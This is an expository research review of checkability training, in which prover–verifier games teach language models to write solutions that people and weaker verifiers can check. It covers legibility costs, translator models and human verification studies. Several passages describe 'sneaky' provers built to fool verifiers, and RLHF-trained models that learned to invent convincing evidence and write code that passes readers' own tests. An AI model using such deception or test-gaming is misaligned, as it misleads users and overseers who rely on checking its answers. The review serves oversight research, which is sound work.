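Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the prover's accuracy. Balanced accuracy rose over the rounds of checkability training, so the verifiers became better at telling the helpful prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The gain didn't come simply from seeing more correct solutions.

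Rare errors are easier to detect when $n$ is large. If one in 50 wrong solutions scores higher than every correct one, the verifier picks a wrong solution 2% of the time with $n=2$ and about 64% of the time with $n=100$.

The test doesn't measure resistance to deception, because its wrong solutions are the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. It also leaves out problems that the prover almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and the excluded problems change with $n$ and with each round. A better score doesn't necessarily mean that people find the solutions easier to judge. Balanced accuracy also rose in runs that rewarded convincingness alone, but a pilot study of such training, which had a smaller verifier and a flawed design, found no significant change in people's accuracy.

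Other researchers leave the mixture of correct and incorrect solutions as it is. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) keeps every problem with at least one correct and one incorrect solution among 32 samples. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, selecting answers with a learned verifier was wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. The paper also reports results separately for problems where correct samples are in the minority. A majority vote is likely to fail on those problems, so they best show whether a verifier helps.

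Researchers can also deliberately damage a verifier to see what best-of-$n$ accuracy shows. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes this test for a model with about one billion parameters solving grade-school problems, with 32 samples per problem.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
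| Perfect verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Perfect verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Perfect verifier with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

Reversing a tenth of the verdicts removed more than 40% of the gain from selection. The format checker gave consistent verdicts about a real property of the solutions, but was no better than chance at finding correct ones.

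### A reader's accuracy and time

If the outputs are for people, the last measurement is how accurately and quickly people can judge them. Kirchner and colleagues gave readers 45 seconds per solution and a roughly equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions. A reader who accepted everything in such a mix would be right about half the time, so overall accuracy can hide a growing tendency to trust the prover. Reporting acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect solutions would show it.

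Judging times also need careful interpretation. Kirchner and colleagues report how long readers took when they judged a solution correctly, so a misleading solution that readers quickly accept doesn't raise this figure, and the time limit caps it.

Readers saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem where possible. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues left out about a third of the problems because their 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore don't cover problems the prover always or never solves.

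The order in which readers see the solutions also matters. In the pilot study, readers judged the rounds in order over a month, so their learning or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the model's training. In the main study, Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions to readers at random.

### How many small checks justify acceptance

A reader doesn't have to judge a whole solution at once. Zhang and colleagues ask how many small checks are enough to justify accepting a claim when both the model and the person can make mistakes. Each check needs three figures:

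- $q$, the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person does the check correctly.
- $c$, the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly.
- $a$, the lowest chance that an honest model answers well enough to pass.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets a false claim through. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most $1-c(1-q)$. For a review with $n$ checks, all of which the claim must pass, the two bounds are

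$$R_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-c_i(1-q)\big),\qquad C_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_i c_i$$

The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $R_n$ and a true one with probability at least $C_n$. The checks don't have to be independent, but the three figures must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the conversation. The bound on false claims holds for any strategy the model uses.

The person can also stop early. They start with an evidence score of 1, divide it by $1-c(1-q)$ after each pass, and reject the claim after any failure. For a false claim, the score can't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The person can therefore accept the claim once the score reaches 20, however many checks that takes.

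Adding checks to a review lowers both the maximum chance of accepting a false claim and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. A false claim has a 20% chance of passing a correctly done check. The reviewer has a 98.5% chance of doing the first check correctly, and this falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. With one check, a false claim could be accepted up to 21% of the time, which is too often, but a second check lowers this limit to 4.5%. With twelve checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls below 80%, so the review should have between two and eleven.

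When review time is fixed, adding checks also leaves less time for each one. Small checks work better than a single reading only if each is much easier than the full reading, by enough to make up for the shorter time per check and the extra chances to reject a true claim.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that one 20-by-20 grid of numbers is the product of two others. A person can check it by multiplying the grids in full, or by using Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the claim by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. The targets are at most 5% false acceptances and at most 10% false rejections.

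| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Under these bounds, four random checks accept too many false claims, and six reject too many true ones. If the assumed mental load of the full multiplication is halved, the single reading also meets both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%. Small checks could lose their advantage in the same way if the reader were more expert.

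Small checks can also be too weak to use, as in the conference schedule with one violated requirement. If there are 100 requirements and a person checks them at random with 90% reliability, a schedule must pass 332 checks to limit the chance of accepting a faulty one to 5%. If only one check in five is random and the others follow up on the model's answers, it must pass 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding the fault. A correct schedule would almost certainly fail at least one of those checks through human error.

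Zhang and colleagues have no data from people. They chose the reliability figures for illustration and used a language model as the verifier in their simulations. An average success rate from a human study wouldn't be enough to replace the illustrative figures, because the bounds must hold at every point in the conversation, even against a model that gives accurate replies but arranges them to make the check hard to do.

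One proposed study would compare a single reading, small checks on a fixed set of evidence, and small checks on evidence that the model supplies on request, with the same total time for each. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether smaller checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether conversation with the model adds anything.

### What to report

A reader of such results needs enough detail to tell which weaknesses apply:

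- **Both acceptance rates, with counts and intervals.** GPT-5.4-mini accepted 2 of 45 wrong first answers on GPQA in the results that Zhang and colleagues give. That is 4.4%, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%.
- **The share of correct answers in the test and in expected use.** Without both, nobody can work out how far to trust an accepted answer.
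- **The source of the wrong answers.** They may be ordinary mistakes, replies from a model told to deceive, or the output of an attacker trained against this verifier. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model whose answers are judged and reporting the difference between models.
- **The attack budget.** This includes the number of steps and repeated runs, what the attacker could see, the definition of success, and how many runs reached the limit without succeeding.
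- **The problems left out.** Balanced tests and human studies both drop problems, and the number dropped can change from round to round.
- **The conditions for human readers.** These include the time limit, the order of the solutions, the mix of correct and incorrect ones, and any readers excluded from the results. Kirchner and colleagues removed four of their 75 readers because their judgements were no better than chance.

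## The accuracy lost when answers must be checkable

A model can score well on all of these measurements and still solve fewer problems than it would have without checkability training. This happened in the 2024 experiment, where the helpful prover was less accurate than a copy of the same model trained only to answer correctly. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) cites *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a post by Jan Leike, one of its co-authors. The phrase "legibility tax" isn't in the post, but Leike defines an alignment tax as any extra cost of aligning an AI system, meaning getting it to do what people intend. The legibility tax is a loss of performance, which Leike separates from development effort and delayed release.

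Researchers usually measure such a loss as a drop in a benchmark score. Leike prefers to measure it as a tax, the extra computation the aligned model needs when answering questions to get back to the old score. If the model always has to answer twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company selling a model, because its customers can easily switch to a competitor. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable.

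### What the 2024 model lost

The correctness-only baseline used the same reinforcement-learning method as the helpful prover and the same small penalty for drifting from its starting point. It had no verifier, and its reward depended only on a program's check of the final answer.

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions got longer because it began solving each problem in several ways within one answer. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Solving a problem several ways may help a model catch its own mistakes, and this reward doesn't penalise text that nobody else can follow. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

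The 2024 paper plots the two accuracies, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives them as about 80% for the baseline trained only for correctness and 60% for the checkability-trained model. OpenAI says checkability training achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. These figures are consistent if the untrained prover solved about 40% of the problems.

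On these figures, the more legible model makes twice as many mistakes. Leike's measure gives a rough estimate of the tax needed to close the gap. If every attempt at every problem had a 60% chance of success, two attempts would include a correct one 84% of the time, so a perfect verifier could close the gap with one extra attempt per problem, a 100% tax. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. If it always solved 60 problems out of 100 and never solved the other 40, extra attempts wouldn't help. Real verifiers also make mistakes, so 100% is probably too low.

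### Reasons to doubt the size of the loss

Kirchner and colleagues say that their measurement of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic". Their prover had to use a single text as both its working and its proof. Trying an approach, abandoning it and starting again can help a model find the answer, but it makes the text harder for a small verifier to judge.

The amount of accuracy lost also depends on when the baseline stops training. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped earlier and kept a less accurate but more legible model. They didn't know of a principled way to choose when to stop.

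The two models also received different amounts of training for correctness. The baseline trained for up to 8,000 steps with that single goal. The helpful prover restarted each round and shared its weights with the sneaky prover, which may be why its accuracy dipped late in each round. Part of the 20-point gap may therefore come from training one model in two opposed roles, which is a drawback of this algorithm rather than of legibility in general.

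### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the first problem by letting one model work out the answer in any way and training a second to turn the working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system, with a frozen solver and a translator that has a faithful and a sneaky role. The translator receives the solver's working, but the verifier receives only the translator's version.

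This division of labour needs a new definition of completeness. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution, and let $v$ be the verifier's score. The two definitions, which must hold for every problem, are

$$\text{2024: } c(x,\pi(x))=v(x,\pi(x))=1\qquad\quad \text{2026: } c(x,\pi(x))=1\implies v(x,\pi(x))=1$$

The 2024 definition requires the prover to solve every problem and have every solution accepted, while the 2026 definition only requires the verifier to accept the solutions that are right. A prover that solves 57 problems out of 100 and gets all 57 accepted meets only the 2026 definition. Kim and Lee argue that the 2026 definition is more natural, because a model can easily be wrong on some problems and give correct, checkable proofs on others.

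The new definition does not require accuracy. A prover that is always wrong meets it, since it has no right answers for the verifier to reject. Accuracy has to come from the solver, and the translator has to preserve it. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer always matches the solver's, right or wrong. This sense is narrower than the one used for faithful explanations, because the translator may reach that answer through completely different reasoning.

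### The theorem and the wrong answers

Kim and Lee prove that a faithful translator and a verifier are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-leading equilibrium with a suitable sneaky translator. For both translators, as in the 2024 game, fitting the role counts first and the verifier's score second. The faithful translator fits its role by keeping the solver's answer, and the sneaky one by giving a wrong answer.

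Most of the proof follows the 2024 argument, including the assumption that the verifier's loss reaches zero. The new case is a problem that the solver gets wrong:

1. The faithful translator has to present the solver's wrong answer, and a sound verifier scores every solution with a wrong answer at 0.
2. The translator can't raise that score by rewriting the solution.
3. It could switch to the right answer, but then it would no longer match the solver, and it would earn less than a faithful translation with a score of 0.

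So it has no reason to change. The user receives a wrong answer with a score of 0, which is a good outcome because the score is a warning not to rely on the answer.

Before training gets that far, the verifier still accepts some wrong answers, and the same reward encourages the faithful translator to make the solver's wrong answers more convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge that both translators are trying to trick the verifier whenever the solver is wrong. Their solver was wrong on 43% of test problems, so this would not be rare.

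Their experiments therefore use the modified reward described earlier, which penalises the faithful translator for making a wrong solution especially convincing. This breaks the condition that a higher score earns a higher reward, so the theorem doesn't cover the reward they trained with. The faithful translator also isn't told whether the solver is right, so it can respond to the penalty only if it can recognise bad working, which is the verifier's job.

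It isn't clear what a good translator should do with a wrong answer. The prompt requires it to use "the exact same reasoning and answer" as the solver and to explain every step without logical leaps. If the solver's reasoning contains a leap, the translator can't follow both instructions. It can copy the leap, which helps the reader find the mistake, or hide the mistake by smoothing the leap over. If it corrects the answer, it gets the same −2 penalty as for any other changed answer. It has no way to report that the working doesn't support the answer, which may be what a user would most like to know.

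### What the accuracy figures show

Kim and Lee tested four models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers out of 1,024. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of one problem.

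The result is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator can therefore keep the accuracy mostly by copying a number. In the library example, it skipped the addition and still gave the right total, which was already in its prompt.

Accuracy could still be lost if the verifier rejected correct answers. If it accepted only 80% of the solver's correct answers after translation, about 46% of problems would end with an answer that was both right and accepted. Kim and Lee don't report how often the verifier accepted right and wrong answers on the test problems. They do report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests that the verifier was improving.

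The comparison with the ordinary game is also shaky. The 22.3% comes from a reproduction abandoned in round 4. It is 35 points below the solver, compared with 20 points in OpenAI's experiment, so training with the ordinary game may have gone unusually badly for these models.

The translated system also had the advantage that its solver could reason at length before the proof was written, whereas the ordinary prover had to write its proof straight away. Kim and Lee say that this may have been another main cause of the legibility tax. The missing test would have a single prover reason privately and then write a proof, with the verifier reading only the proof. If that prover also reached about 57%, there would be no need for a separate translator.

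Some other features of the experiment limit how far the result carries:

- The solver and translator both started from Llama 2, which came out in 2023, and all the problems came from one grade-school dataset. Harder problems would give a strong model more accuracy to lose.
- The solver trained on the same 8,000 problems that the translators later used. It was probably right more often on those than on new problems, so the translators saw fewer wrong solutions in training than they would in use.
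- A translator adds computation to every answer. If a translation is about as long as the solver's working, Leike's measure would put the tax near 100%, even though accuracy hasn't changed. The rounds of extra training add to the development cost.

### Whether training for results makes reasoning unreadable

A translator is worth this trouble only if models trained for results write things that others can't follow. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without such training, which reduced legibility in both the 2024 baseline and the multi-listener experiments.

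*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a milder problem. During reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. When the researchers added a reward for sticking to one language, the model did so consistently, and it scored about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding than without the reward. That is a small legibility tax, but text in a single language can still be very hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that rewarding readable reasoning directly may teach a model to hide its intentions.

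Evidence from comparisons between models is less clear. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer opening parts of a piece of reasoning, let it finish the problem each time, and averaged how often it got the right answer. A high average means the reasoning helps a weaker model from early on.

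More accurate models tended to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, came first and third for helpfulness. The overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17. The models differ in many ways besides how hard their developers trained them for results, so the pattern can't show that such training caused the difference in helpfulness.

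Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, so their main measure covers sound reasoning and doesn't test whether a reader could catch a mistake. They found that it helped predict how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less predictive for questions that depend on facts.

Their results also cast doubt on whether shorter answers are more legible. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters wrote 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh for helpfulness, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second. This is another reason to question whether the shorter solutions from Kim and Lee's translator are easier to check.

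People find long reasoning hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on different kinds of reasoning, paired with correct answers to questions about which events overlapped in time. DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, assigning 25 to each kind and showing each person five examples. On a five-point scale for "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", R1's reasoning scored 3.46. GPT-4o-mini's summaries of it, each under 100 words, scored 4.55.

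In Bhambri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini acted as a translator without any special training. Commercial systems already do something similar: Roytburg and colleagues note that several proprietary models show users only a summary of their reasoning. But participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study didn't have to tell right answers from wrong ones. A smooth summary could make a wrong answer easier to believe, and people's ratings of how well they understood it wouldn't reveal that.

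## Whether people find the outputs easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues asked people to tell right answers from wrong ones in a small pilot study and a larger main study. Their claim that checkability training helps people is based on both studies.

### The main study

Seventy-five contractors judged solutions to the grade-school test problems. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The researchers gave every contractor a random, balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, and dropped problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

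This produced 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person. Split equally among ten models, that is about 1,600 each, and chance alone would move a model's measured accuracy by about two percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Leaving out the four contractors who did no better than chance probably widened the gaps between models slightly, because guessing pulls every model's measured accuracy towards 50%.

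Contractors had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. Their instructions said they didn't need to solve the problem themselves and might not have time to read everything. In one sample task, about the weight of a container holding five animals, the question and solution come to about 240 words plus a long chain of sums. Most adults would need about a minute to read the words alone. The study therefore measured how well people judge solutions they barely have time to read.

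No contractor worked for more than four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. OpenAI paid them for completing tasks, whether or not they judged correctly, and didn't tell them which judgements were right.

The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. A contractor who marked a solution "false" because of a faulty step would therefore be scored as wrong if the final answer was right.

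### Recovery, not improvement

Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate when checking the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve. Users most need to check solutions to those problems, because there are few errors to catch on problems a model nearly always gets right.

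With the helpful prover, contractors became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end of training, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than the starting model.

Legibility rose over the rounds but reached the starting model's level only at the end, so solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than those the model wrote before training. OpenAI summarised the result by saying that the training made text easier for people to evaluate. This is true compared with the early rounds and the correctness-only model, but not compared with the starting model.

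The starting model sets a high standard for clarity, because its developers had trained it on human-written derivations. Solving more problems while staying as clear is useful, but the study doesn't show that a small verifier can teach a model to write more clearly than the human examples it learned from.

The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. The study therefore tested whether people can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model is trying to be right, but not when it is trying to deceive them.

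### The pilot study

The evidence about deception comes from the pilot, in which ten contractors had one minute to judge each sneaky solution. They labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. The abstract of the 2024 paper presents this decline alongside the main study's gains as though both were equally well supported.

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. If practice had made them better judges by the later rounds, the sneaky solutions became even harder to judge than the results suggest. But tiredness or boredom would have made them worse judges even if the solutions hadn't changed.

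The human data on models trained with a verifier as large as the prover also came from the pilot, so the view that people benefit only when the verifier is much weaker depends partly on the same ten people.

### Training for convincingness alone

The pilot contractors also judged solutions from training for convincingness alone, and their accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds.

One possible reason is that this training gives the verifier poor examples to learn from. Without a sneaky role, the incorrect solutions come from a prover whose accuracy is collapsing, and many may contain errors that a person would notice immediately. A verifier that learns to reject these wouldn't push the prover towards solutions that make subtle errors visible.

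The study may also have been too small to detect a gain. If the training really raised readers' accuracy by an average of five points, with a standard deviation of ten points between readers, a standard test on ten readers would detect the gain only about three times in ten. Tiredness could also have cancelled out a gain. Comparing this result with the main study's gains can't show that the sneaky role is what helps people, because the two studies had different readers, time limits and orders of presentation.

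### When training teaches a model to persuade

Other experiments show how training against a stand-in for human judgement can harm people's judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained to maximise a score meant to predict people's approval. They tested models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing programs.

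For the passages, the score came from a reward model trained either on careful judgements of similar answers or on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the score depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a preliminary study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer to the passage questions, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The acceptance rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

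| Task and training score | Readers' errors before | Readers' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, careful judgements | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks, but readers approved of their answers more often afterwards. When the score came from careful judgements, readers did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they still used the full three minutes on the passages after training and spent slightly longer on the programs.

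The trained models learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong choice, while the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained models' programs had more tangled logic, so readers relied on tests, and the wrong programs passed the tests the readers wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the reader tried. An untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the reader's first test.

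This differs from checkability training in two ways. The score stayed fixed instead of being retrained on wrong answers that had scored highly, and the training didn't use the correct answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

That seems to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness alone makes solutions harder to judge, but the two teams measured different things. Wen and colleagues report how often readers accepted wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues also count how often readers rejected right ones, and a reader who can't understand a solution may reject a right answer as easily as accept a wrong one. The tasks and the length of training differed too.

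### Explanations that readers can't check

Explanations can mislead readers even when the model wasn't trained to mislead them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether factual claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, in one of five conditions. People were right 59% of the time with no help, 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT, and 73% with passages from Wikipedia, but reading the passages took two and a half times as long as reading the explanation.

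The average doesn't show how much readers deferred to the explanation. When its conclusion was right, readers judged the claim correctly 87% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so a reader who accepted every explanation would have been right more often than the average person in the study.

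Showing people one explanation for the claim and one against it reduced this over-reliance, but didn't make them more accurate than the passages did. Many participants wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Readers can check a solution to a grade-school math problem by comparing every number with the question, but they have to look elsewhere to check a factual explanation.

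*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models raised belief about as readily as they lowered it, and participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory, but later corrections reversed the effect.

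Splitting an argument into steps only partly helps people check it. The research organisation Ought (2020) built short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. People who judged only the main claim did no better than chance. Judging the steps exposed some false claims, but Zhang and colleagues note that people's verdicts on single steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable. Some errors also can't be seen in a single step, such as when the sneaky prover uses the wrong number for Aliya's age.

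### Human studies since 2024

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee list human evaluation as future work. Several other recent studies are relevant, though their models weren't trained against a verifier.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 undergraduates 40 competition-level maths answers, half of them wrong. Students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when shown only the question and answer, and 80.9% when also shown the model's reasoning. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These students could work out many of the problems themselves, which shows why a study needs an answer-only condition.

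Three language models judged the same answers. With the reasoning visible, their agreement with the students had a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This moderately supports using models in place of people, though the two still disagree in many cases.

Zhu and colleagues then used model judges to track one model through training on grade-school problems. Reading the model's reasoning let the judges catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had misjudged without it before the model trained on people's preferences, and 60.2% afterwards. Rewriting grade-school solutions in a simpler or more structured style also made them harder for the judges to assess. Rewriting helped when the rewriter first compared the solution with other attempts at the problem and pointed out disagreements. This suggests that a translator should expose doubts about a solution as well as tidy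 it.

Layout affects how well people can check an answer, and a model that reads only plain text can't measure that effect. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people the same grade-school reasoning in one of four formats. Readers of plain text detected 73.5% of planted errors, and readers of an interactive diagram detected 85.6%. The diagram readers were also slightly faster, taking 57.9 seconds instead of 64.7. Both times are well above the 45 seconds that Kirchner and colleagues allowed for similar problems. However, nine in ten of the solutions in the pool contained an error, so the study is weak evidence about how often readers reject correct solutions.

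In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to express confidence so that a simulated listener would accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The simulated listener also began to reject more right answers. Human listeners rejected only one more right answer from the trained model than from the original, so the simulation overestimated this effect in people.

### What would break the transfer

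A prover trained against a small verifier learns to avoid errors that the verifier catches, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the verifier misses. Whether people benefit depends on how often they miss those errors too.

Suppose that the verifier catches 90% of a model's wrong solutions, and that people accept 20% of the ones it catches and 60% of the ones it misses. Before training, people accept 24% of all wrong solutions. If training removes every error that the verifier catches, the model makes fewer mistakes, but people accept 60% of those it still makes. If people accepted only 10% of the wrong solutions that the verifier misses, the same training would lower the share of wrong solutions they accept from 19% to 10%.

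The sneaky solutions include both obvious and subtle errors. Almost any adult would notice the claim that November has 11 days, but a hurried reader would probably miss the mistake in dividing 1,150 by 400.

Several other differences could break the link:

- **Knowledge.** In grade-school problems, the question contains everything a reader needs. In medicine or history, a small model may have memorised facts that the reader doesn't know, or the reverse.
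- **Stamina.** A model reads the last line of a long solution as readily as the first. A solution that restates every fact might raise the verifier's accuracy and exhaust a person.
- **Difficulty.** Most adults can solve the problems in the 2024 study. Checkability matters most for answers that the reader couldn't have produced, and there people may lean on tone and layout, as the fact-checkers did.
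- **Pressure from people.** If a company also trains the model on users' approval, the model can learn to exploit human weaknesses directly, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### A trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would compare solutions from several sources on the same set of problems, chosen before any training. All the models should start from the same weights.

| What readers see | What it would show |
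|---|---|
| The question and a proposed answer only | Whether solutions help at all |
| Solutions from the starting model | Whether training improved on its starting point |
| Solutions from a correctness-only model, stopped when it is as accurate as the checkability-trained one | Whether checkability training beats stopping early |
| Solutions from a model trained for convincingness alone | Whether the sneaky role is needed |
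| Solutions from the checkability-trained model | The effect of the full method |

The wrong solutions should come from three sources: each model's ordinary mistakes, a new attacker trained against the final verifier, and an attacker trained, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, against a model that predicts human approval. The last attacker is trained to exploit people's blind spots instead of the verifier's, so it tests whether a robust verifier makes people any harder to fool.

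Readers should see the solutions in random order, with some allowed 45 seconds and others several minutes, and should earn more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement of a passage answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Half the problems should be too hard for most readers to solve. Zhu and colleagues offer a useful score that averages accuracy over four groups, based on whether the answer is right and whether the problem is easy to judge without the reasoning. This prevents a reader from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right or by solving only the easy problems.

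The main outcome should be the share of wrong solutions that readers accept, reported alongside the share of correct solutions they accept. To detect a fall in accepted wrong solutions from 30% to 25% with 80% power, the trial needs about 1,250 judgements of wrong solutions for each model, and more if judgements by the same reader are strongly correlated. This is feasible because Kirchner and colleagues collected almost 16,000 judgements. The researchers should also set the rules for excluding readers in advance, and record the verifier's score for every solution to test whether readers are more likely to accept the wrong solutions that it scores highly.

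Checkability training passes if, compared with the starting model, readers accept fewer wrong solutions, including those from both attackers, and reject no more correct ones. If readers improve only on ordinary mistakes, the training helps people use an honest model but doesn't protect them from a deceptive one. If wrong solutions from the attacker trained against the final verifier fool readers more often than the starting model's ordinary mistakes do, the errors that fool the small verifier also fool people, and repeated rounds of training may be making those errors harder to see.

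## Forms of checkable answer beyond worked mathematics

Grade-school maths problems suit checkability training because each has a known numerical answer. For most other tasks, a developer has to decide what form the answer should take before choosing a checker. A program can come with tests or a proof, a factual claim can come with a quotation, and an algorithm's output can come with a short certificate. Passing a check shows something different for each form, and it never fully establishes that the answer is correct.

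| Form of answer | What the checker examines | What acceptance shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Outputs for chosen inputs | The code works on those inputs | Any other input |
| Code with a proof | Every logical step from the code to a specification | The code meets the specification on every allowed input | The specification |
| Formal proof in a system such as Lean | Every inference | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the intended one |
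| Algorithm with a certificate | Evidence for one answer | That answer is right for the data given | The data, or the question |
| Claim with a quotation or citation | The source | The source exists and, for a quotation, contains those words | Context, the source's reliability, and whether it supports the claim |
| Program split into parts | Each part, read by a person | The person found no fault | Faults the person missed, including faults between parts |

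### One function, one test and two specifications

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def largest(nums):
    best = 0
    for x in nums:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function passes a test that checks whether it returns 7 for the list 5, 3, 7. But for the list −4, −2 it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

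A specification states what must hold for every input, not just the tested ones. For any non-empty list, the result must:

1. be at least as large as every number in the list, and
2. be one of the numbers in the list.

A program verifier tries to prove, without running the code, that it meets both conditions. For a loop it needs an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. The natural invariant for condition 2 is that `best` is one of the numbers in the list. This fails before the first pass because `best` starts at 0, so the failed proof points to the faulty line. If `best` starts as the first number in the list, the invariant holds at the start, and each pass either keeps `best` or replaces it with another number from the list. The verifier can then prove both conditions for lists of any length.

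If the specification had contained only condition 1, the verifier would have accepted the faulty function. `best` never goes down, and it rises whenever the loop reaches a larger number, so the result is never smaller than any number in the list. The proof would be valid, but the function would still return 0 for −4 and −2.

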